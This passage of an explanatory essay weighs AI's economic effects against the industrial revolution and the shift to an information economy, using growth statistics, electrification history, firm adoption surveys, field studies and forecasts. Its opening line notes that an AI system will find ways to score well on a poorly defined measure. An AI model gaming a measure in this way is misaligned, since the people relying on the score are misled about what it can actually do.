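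Another critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that most of the work is defining the right measure, because a system will find ways to score well on a bad one. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a new game, and that a better learning algorithm usually helps everywhere. The Transformer, for instance, was designed for translation but helped with other tasks too. Patel's first measure is weaker than he suggests, because GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, so measuring text prediction would not have revealed the arrival of reasoning models.

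Continual learning is harder to measure than either. If the only way to know whether a model can learn a job over six months is to wait six months, even a million AI researchers can't shorten the wait. They could run many trials at once, or simulate an office where six months pass in a day, but the simulation would have to include whatever makes real jobs hard to learn. Patel's argument is much stronger if a shorter test can predict the result of the long one, but nobody has shown that yet.

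Infobae's account of who had the ideas at OpenAI is the most direct evidence so far. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for basic training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Two months and a few interviews are not enough to establish a trend, but one interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long.

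## How the industrial and information revolutions are measured

People were already comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution when the best chess programs were still weak players. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that a new technological revolution was under way, in "the mechanization of intellectual processes". The unreliable 1970 *Life* article claimed that his colleagues expected an intelligent machine to set off "the third Industrial Revolution" and end war and poverty. Muehlhauser also found a 1982 *Fortune* article whose first sentence ranked real machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, though most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

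None of these writers explained what would make the two comparable. The Industrial Revolution and the later shift to an information economy were both enormous changes, but they look very different in the statistics, and AI could match one but not the other.

### Growth in Britain

The usual measure of an industrial revolution is output per person, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to estimates of output per person in England, and later Britain, from 1270 onwards. They chose by eye the years when the trend changed.

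| Period | Growth in output per person a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% | about 2,300 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 83 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 257 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 68 |

The doubling times in the last column follow from the growth rates. If output per person grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For 1.03%, this is 0.693 / 0.01025, or about 68 years. Over a seventy-year life, output per person would grow by about a fifth at the rate of 1707 to 1822 and double at the rate that followed. The 2,300 years in the first row is much less certain, because the margin of error for that period includes zero growth.

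A jump in output is different from a rise in its growth rate. The Black Death killed nearly half the population around 1350 and left output per person 36% higher, but growth afterwards was as slow as before. Growth sped up after 1663, but only for 44 years. After 1822 it sped up again and stayed faster, so that by 1913 output per person was about twice what the previous trend would have produced.

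Historians used to date the start of fast growth in Britain earlier than they do now. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 figures implied that labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later argued for a much slower start. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) reports newer data that broadly support them, with output per hour growing by only 0.29% a year from 1800 to 1830. On these figures, output per hour rose by about 19% in the 70 years from 1760 to 1830, and by 88% in the 43 years from 1830 to 1873.

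Crafts estimates that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830, because only a small part of the economy used it. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but even an economist with perfect statistics could reasonably have considered it disappointing sixty years later.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from wages instead, after allowing for the effect of plagues on the population. They too found that growth was slow at first and rose later, from zero before 1600 to 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. However, they attribute much of the faster growth in total output to the falling importance of land in production.

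### The movement off the land

Most of the movement of workers from farming into industry happened before there were any factories. In *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, Shaw-Taylor (2024) estimates that 64% of men in England and Wales worked in farming in 1601, 47% in 1701, 28% in 1851 and 11% in 1911.

For the years before 1800, he and his colleagues relied heavily on wills and lists of dead people's goods. Farmers were about twenty times as likely as labourers to leave such a document, so a simple count would include far too many farmers. The researchers corrected for this using parishes that also had baptism records, which covered rich and poor alike.

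Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, reports that the share of men who made physical goods, including buildings, rose from 30% in 1601 to 43% in 1701, then barely changed until after 1900. Before about 1750, producing more goods took more carpenters, weavers and blacksmiths. Afterwards, machines let each worker produce much more, so manufacturing could grow without taking a larger share of the workforce. Mining and services must therefore have taken up most of the share of workers that farming continued to lose.

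*When did Britain industrialise?* (Broadberry et al., 2012) gives a rival estimate, with farming at 37% of Britain's labour force by 1759. The two estimates cover different groups of workers, but both place much of the change in job shares before the age of steam. Job shares and growth rates can therefore change at different times. Dating the revolution by job shares alone would place it in the seventeenth century, before the rise of factories.

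### The information economy

The best evidence for the move to an information economy comes from what people do at work. In *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962), the economist Fritz Machlup calculated that education, research, the media, and the machines and services that handle information made up 29% of American output in 1958. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the sociologist Daniel Bell described a shift from making goods to providing services, in which professional and technical workers became more important. White-collar workers had outnumbered blue-collar workers in the United States since 1956.

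In *The Information Economy* (1977), a study for the US Department of Commerce, Marc Porat also counted information work inside other industries, such as that of a car maker's accountants and managers. By this broader definition, information activities produced 46% of American output in 1967 and employed nearly half the workforce, up from about an eighth in 1900.

Porat's date of 1967 makes it hard to argue that computers caused the change. The first commercial microprocessor came out in 1971, and most information workers in 1967 still used paper, typewriters and telephones. As in Britain, the jobs had changed before the most famous machines arrived. If office jobs change while AI becomes common in offices, the timing alone won't prove that AI changed them.

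### Computers and productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American output per hour outside farming had slowed from about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 to 1.3% between 1972 and 1988, and it slowed further to 0.8% between 1988 and 1996, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). People call this conflict between visible technology and slow growth the productivity paradox.

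One explanation is that computers were still a small part of the economy. To estimate how much an input adds to growth, economists multiply its growth rate by the share of national income it earns. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware grew by 17% a year and earned 0.9% of income, while software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Together they added 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7, or about 0.26 percentage points a year, to growth, which is a lot for such small inputs but far too little to offset the slowdown.

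Another explanation is that the statistics missed some of the benefits. For example, computers let airlines take reservations at any hour, which customers value but which may not increase measured output. Paul David thought this was part of the answer, but he put more weight on the time firms need to reorganise around a new technology.

American productivity growth recovered from 1995 to 2004, when output per hour grew by about 3% a year, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. It then slowed to around 1.4%. The nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at 1.5% a year. Britain had no such rise. By Crafts's figures, its output per hour grew by 2.18% a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.08% from 1995 to 2007, and 0.07% from 2007 to 2016.

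### Why the information transition is a lower bar

The growth rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points in America after 1995, compared with about 0.8 in Britain after 1822. But the American rise lasted nine years, while the British one lasted at least ninety. To be comparable to the industrial revolution, AI would have to raise the growth rate and keep it high for decades. A much lower standard applies to the shift to an information economy, which AI could match just by changing what a large part of the workforce does.

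Even a comparison with the industrial revolution is ambiguous, so anyone who predicts a new one should say whether they expect growth to rise by the same multiple or by the same number of percentage points. British growth rose almost fourfold after 1822, from a very low base. If growth in a rich country is now 2% a year, a fourfold rise would take it to 8%, and output per person would double in nine years. Adding the same number of percentage points as Britain gained would take growth to only about 2.8%, and doubling would take 25 years.

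A lower bar doesn't mean that computers did less for growth than steam engines. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the IMF's magazine, points out that the productivity gains from computing were faster and larger than the early gains from steam. He also cites Robert Gordon's argument that some of the easiest improvements, such as electric light and running water, were made in the twentieth century and can't be repeated. Without computers, growth might have slowed even more.

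### General-purpose technologies

Economists call inventions such as steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies because they raise productivity in many industries. A better bread oven, in Kishtainy's example, helps only bakers. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg emphasised that a general-purpose technology also makes research in other industries more productive. Electric motors, for instance, saved energy and gave engineers new ways to design factories.

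Later writers turned this into criteria: a lot of room for improvement, many uses, and strong links with other technologies. These are fairly easy to meet, and one list of qualifying technologies included the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and mass production. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Kishtainy thinks AI probably qualifies, but qualifying would not by itself put AI on the level of the industrial revolution.

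### Why electric factories took so long

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compares Solow's puzzle with the slow spread of electricity through American factories. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by the end of the decade electric motors supplied less than half a percent of factories' mechanical power. They supplied about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and did not pass half until around 1919.

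In a typical steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power to the machines. The layout depended on the shafts, and changing one section could mean stopping the whole plant. At first, many owners used electric motors just to turn sections of shaft, and each section drove a group of machines. This saved some energy but left most of the old factory as it was.

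The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be lighter, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could change one part of the line while the rest kept running.

Owners had good reasons to wait. They already had working factories, and scrapping them early would have been expensive. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large power stations replaced small generators inside factories. In the 1920s, owners invested heavily in new factories, which could use the better layout from the start.

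The effect on productivity was large. For about three decades, American manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by over 5% a year. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

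Electricity was not the only cause. The First World War and new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and relative to prices, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to use labour efficiently, and electric factories made that easier.

Some firms adopted early office computers without changing how they worked, much as factories had used electric motors to turn their old shafts. David describes firms that bought personal computers and used them as display terminals for a central mainframe, a job that much cheaper equipment could do.

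The comparison with electricity can be misused, because anyone can defend a technology that has no effect by saying it needs another thirty years. But signs of electricity's importance appeared before the productivity boom. Motors' share of factory power doubled between 1899 and 1904, and some factories were already using new layouts. Researchers can look for similar signs with AI. The wait may also be shorter for AI. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam and electricity took a long time to raise productivity, while computing did so sooner.

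### Definitions of a larger revolution

Crafts thinks the most important result of the Industrial Revolution was a new "method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. He argues that AI could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution if it makes research itself more productive. This is a higher standard than being a technology with many uses. Garfinkel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, arguing that AI is starting to become a general-purpose technology and could also be a "revolutionary technology".

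Holden Karnofsky set this higher standard in 2016 when he defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People who want a number often use growth in world output of 20% to 30% a year, which is roughly ten times the recent rate and would double the world economy in less than four years.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought that people were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they proposed three levels:

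| Level | Extent of the change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change in one area | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Change as large as the greatest transitions in history | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

So they use "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative". Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI will be transformative while expecting the same effects.

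*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) combines rough estimates of world output over two million years and describes them as three kinds of growth. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, while industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. These figures aren't comparable with the British per-person figures because they measure total output, which also rises with population.

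In this model, the world economy doubles every 6.3 years under industry, about 144 times faster than under farming. If the next kind of growth were faster by the same factor, the economy would double about every 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's history is weak evidence for a forecast because it depends on two transitions and very poor data. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who had himself built a mathematical model of long-run growth doubted that the data could support fancy mathematics. Hanson's figure for industrial growth is also hard to reconcile with growth since he wrote. The world economy was then doubling about every 15 years, and he explained the difference by saying that the transition to industrial growth was still under way. If so, growth should have sped up, but Open Philanthropy reports that world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. The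 history is more useful as a reminder that growth rates have changed enormously before, so today's rate need not last.

An even more extreme possibility is an economic singularity, in which productivity grows without limit and people become unnecessary for production. Kishtainy points out that machines could improve themselves without causing this, since much of the economy is physical, and somebody or something would still have to do jobs like cutting hair and calming crying toddlers.

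### What to measure

Wages would have been a misleading measure of the industrial revolution in the early nineteenth century. Kishtainy cites Robert Allen's finding that British output per worker rose for decades while real wages stagnated. Spinning machines helped weavers at first, because cheaper yarn increased demand for cloth, but weaving machines later ruined them. Bouscasse and colleagues, however, attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. If they are right, we can infer little about the machines' effects from the low wages.

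Labour's share of national income is a better sign of whether machines are replacing people altogether. Past technologies took over old tasks but eventually created new ones for people, and labour's share stayed fairly stable for much of the twentieth century. A machine that could also do most of the new tasks might break that pattern.

A judgement about AI could therefore use these measures:

- The share of workers whose main activity has changed. A shift of about a third of the workforce over two generations would match the growth of information work in the United States, provided that AI caused it.
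- Growth in output per hour. A rise that ends after ten years would resemble the computer boom. Growth at several times its previous rate, lasting for decades, would resemble the industrial revolution.
- The number of industries in which productivity speeds up at about the same time. Gains across most of them would suggest a general-purpose technology.
- How many firms have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to old routines. This could show up years before the productivity figures improve.
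- Labour's share of income. A large and lasting fall would mean that AI was replacing people without creating enough new work for them.

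## Whether AI's economic effect meets those measures

By late 2026, AI had changed what American businesses spend money on much more than how many people they employ or how much those people produce. Labour's share of income has fallen to a record low, but it began falling long before ChatGPT, and productivity is growing more slowly than it did during the computer boom.

### Adoption by firms

The US Census Bureau began asking businesses in September 2023 whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. In early October 2026 it was 24.6%.

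Later that month the bureau changed the question again, because an executive order had directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. Those figures seem to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers may be keener on new software than most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

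Firm size explains some of the disagreement, because most firms are tiny. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Census data that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 23% of those with one to four. Last winter, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

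Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below the share that did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. So adoption seems to be rising steadily, by about seven percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about 2030.

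Few firms seem to have reorganised around AI, the kind of change that eventually made electric factories so productive. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would gain less than 4% on a 40-hour week. Programmers probably use it far more, but they are a small part of the workforce.

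### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, but that contribution would disappear if companies stopped building. An office that had learned to do its accounts in half the time with AI would still be more productive, so the lasting effect of AI depends on its use.

The effect of building is easy to see in growth and investment figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4%. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* puts growth in the first two quarters at 2.5% and 2.2%. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%.

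These investment figures exaggerate the effect on GDP, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that goes to foreign manufacturers, statisticians add $100 million for the investment and subtract $80 million for the imports, so GDP rises by $20 million.

Some data-centre construction also displaces other construction. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, an opinion column, points out that investment in other business structures has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in some places can't find construction workers. It also argues that richer households are spending more because their shares have gone up. That extra spending would depend on what investors expect from AI, and could vanish if their expectations changed.

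### Productivity and labour's share

Output per hour is a better sign of whether people are getting much out of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a preliminary rise of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, gives revised growth rates of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Productivity growth has slowed since 2024 while AI has spread.

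Productivity growth looks better over a longer period. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. After nearly seven years, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate, compared with about 14% higher after nine years of the computer boom. AI can't explain all of the recent gain, because ChatGPT came out about three years into the period.

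There is also no sign yet of gains across most industries like those seen with electricity in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter, rising in durable goods and falling in nondurable goods. One quarter is weak evidence, but a general-purpose technology should eventually help factories as well as offices.

Labour's share of output was 53.0% in that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been falling since about 2000, for reasons economists still argue about, and AI could have caused at most the latest part of the decline. On its face, the record low is the best evidence of a large change, but it would be more convincing if the share were falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

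### Jobs

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. The answers two years earlier were nearly the same. However, a firm that replaced two clerks with two engineers would also report no change, so the survey could miss changes in particular occupations.

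*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that have done this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to that of other workers after chatbots became common. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. If AI was the cause, this could be an early sign of much wider effects.

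Humlum and Vestergaard cast some doubt on that explanation. They found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted AI. Something else may have reduced hiring in the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology jobs. Gimbel and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, find that the overall mix of American occupations has been broadly stable. A change as large as the shift to an information economy would move about a third of the workforce over two generations, so it could have begun without showing up clearly in three years of data.

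### Field studies

Studies inside firms show more clearly what AI does for individual workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

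METR got the opposite result with experienced programmers in 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

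METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included zero. Many developers kept tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI out of the experiment, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger trial, in which half of 7,137 office workers were given an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. After six months, they were spending 1.3 hours a week less on email than the other workers, but about as long in meetings. Workers can change how they write emails on their own, but they can't change a meeting unless their colleagues change too. Factory owners had a similar problem, on a larger scale, with their overhead shafts.

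Saving time does not always lead to more output, either. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the chatbots had no noticeable effect on their earnings or recorded hours.

### Acemoglu's estimate

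Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used results of this kind to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the average cost saving from AI by the share of work it affects, measured by value. If AI affects a tenth of all work and makes it 20% cheaper, the economy gains about 2%.

His own inputs were lower. He estimated that about 20% of work was exposed to AI, but thought that using AI would be profitable for only 23% of that over ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

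That estimate now looks too low, mainly because his inputs describe what GPT-4 and early chatbots could do. Agents can now complete some tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If 40% of work is exposed, AI is worth using for half of it, and the total saving is 30%, the gain is 6% over ten years, or 0.6 points a year. This is close to the 0.65 points that Karger and colleagues cite for the computer boom of the late 1990s. They also report an estimate by Aghion and Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks are worth automating.

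The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about twice what Acemoglu expected for the whole economy over ten years. But nine in ten of them report no effect on productivity over the past three years, so their forecast may be optimistic. Official statistics can't resolve this, because the gain Acemoglu expected, about 0.07 percentage points a year, would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

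Acemoglu's formula also treats AI as a one-off cut in costs, so it leaves out any increase in the rate of invention. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the formula for omitting the possible harm to later progress if people who rely on AI contribute less to the general stock of knowledge. The formula also multiplies a share by a saving, which is accurate only for fairly small changes, so it is of little use for studying an economy in which machines do most of the work.

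### Explosive growth

Models of explosive growth describe that economy. Normally, adding machines has diminishing returns because people have to run them. In a typical textbook model, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by about 30%. If the machines can also replace the workers, doubling the machines doubles output.

Suppose a robot worker costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year after upkeep, and its owner spends half of that on more robots. The number of robots then grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. If robot researchers find a way to halve the cost of a robot, the growth rate rises to 50%. The extra output can pay for more researchers, who may make robots cheaper still.

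Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that people used to play this role. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which led to more food. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, but machines that could do research might restore it.

New ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also supports twice as many machine researchers, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it supports more than that, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

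Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2024 and, according to Karger and colleagues, gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They thought regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of making AI do what people intend might prevent it. Explosive growth would not necessarily make workers richer. In a model by Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

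### The slowest task

The example above assumes that robots can do everything, and the main objection to these models is that real robots won't. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes half of it a thousand times faster. The job now takes five hours and 18 seconds, so output per hour has almost doubled, but making the AI even faster could save at most another 18 seconds. Economists call the remaining five hours a weak link.

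If the whole economy worked like this job and took 20 years to change, doubling output would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work, output could rise tenfold, or about 12% a year over the same period. The result depends much more on how much work is left for people than on how well AI does the rest.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a growth model published in 2019. Farming, for example, became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so they spent a growing share of their income on other things. Economic growth then depended increasingly on industries that were improving more slowly.

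The weak-link objection is strong for the next few years, because machines are still poor at much physical work and at jobs with no clear test of success. It gets weaker as machines take over those tasks. If they could do every task, only unavoidable delays would remain. For example, a medical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

### What economists and AI experts expect

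Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to assume fast progress in AI and predict how that would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents by 2030, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual GDP growth.

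| Group | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

None of these forecasts is close to the 20% to 30% growth that people often use to define transformative AI. But the economists' rapid forecast for the 2040s is one percentage point above their ordinary one. Britain's growth per person rose by about 0.8 points after 1822, so a one-point rise that lasted ninety years would be comparable to the industrial revolution in percentage points. The proportional increase would be much smaller, because growth would be about 1.4 times its ordinary rate, whereas Britain's rate almost quadrupled.

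The economists also expected that, if progress is rapid, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about ten million jobs, to AI.

The economists attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow adoption, work that still depends on people, and shortages of energy and chips, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. That is weak evidence about the rapid scenario, since no developed economy has ever had the kind of AI that scenario assumes.

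Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but people willing to spend eight hours on these questions may still differ from those who aren't. The median economist was also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

Most of the disagreement about long-run effects came from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive, so more impressive models alone won't settle it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a separate panel of experts expects AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040. That sounds closer to electricity than to the whole industrial revolution.

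### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to use them, and the reorganisation of firms and laws around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For instance, a hospital has to find out whether a system is safe for its patients, and a better benchmark score does little to speed that up.

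They also warned against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In an August 2024 survey they cited, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Two years later, the executives who average 1.5 hours of use a week are not far above that range.

If they are right, the contrast between AI's abilities and its economic effects is not puzzling. In two years, language models went from making mistakes on school arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant details to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, while growth and employment stayed close to normal. That progress belongs to the first stage, but the economic effects depend on all the stages.

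Critics at the AI Futures Project replied that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because people can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to rebuild anything. That is true of individual use, but shared routines didn't change in Dillon's experiment. The effects may also be real but hard to measure. A student who gets free tutoring from a chatbot is better off, though GDP hardly changes. This may be part of the answer, but it can't explain why so many executives see no effect in their own firms.

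The critics' better argument is about future systems. In a later joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with several of the people behind *AI 2027* that AI would remain a normal technology until AGI in a strong sense arrived, and that such AGI would not be normal if developed and deployed soon. Much of today's slow adoption comes from having to fit work around AI's weaknesses. A machine that could learn a job over several months, as a new employee does, would let firms skip much of that redesign. The theory of slow diffusion therefore depends partly on continual learning remaining unsolved.

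### Intelligence and economic effect

An economic revolution doesn't require true intelligence, as the steam engine showed. In Acemoglu's formula, a machine's effect on productivity depends only on how much work it affects and how much money it saves on that work. A mediocre assistant that makes 40% of all work 15% cheaper adds 6% to productivity. A machine that did all the work of research mathematicians at no cost would add perhaps 0.01%, until people found practical uses for the theorems. This is one reason the mathematical results of 2026 are a poor guide to economic growth.

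Explosive growth would require close to human-level performance across nearly all tasks, including physical work and research, because any necessary job that machines couldn't do would limit total output. The ability to learn quickly would also matter, since a changing economy keeps creating unfamiliar jobs. Whether the machines thought as people do, or were conscious, would affect output only if it changed what they could do or how people were willing to treat them.

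True intelligence would not guarantee a revolution either. It could cost too much to run, governments could forbid a machine lawyer to practise, and clients might prefer a person anyway. The survey's rapid scenario removes the cost problem, but in it AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all, and laws and habits could still slow its use. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, and neither laws nor habits limited their use, growth of 3.5% would be surprisingly low. It would mean that shortages of power stations, factories and experiments were holding the economy back almost as much as the shortage of human workers had before.
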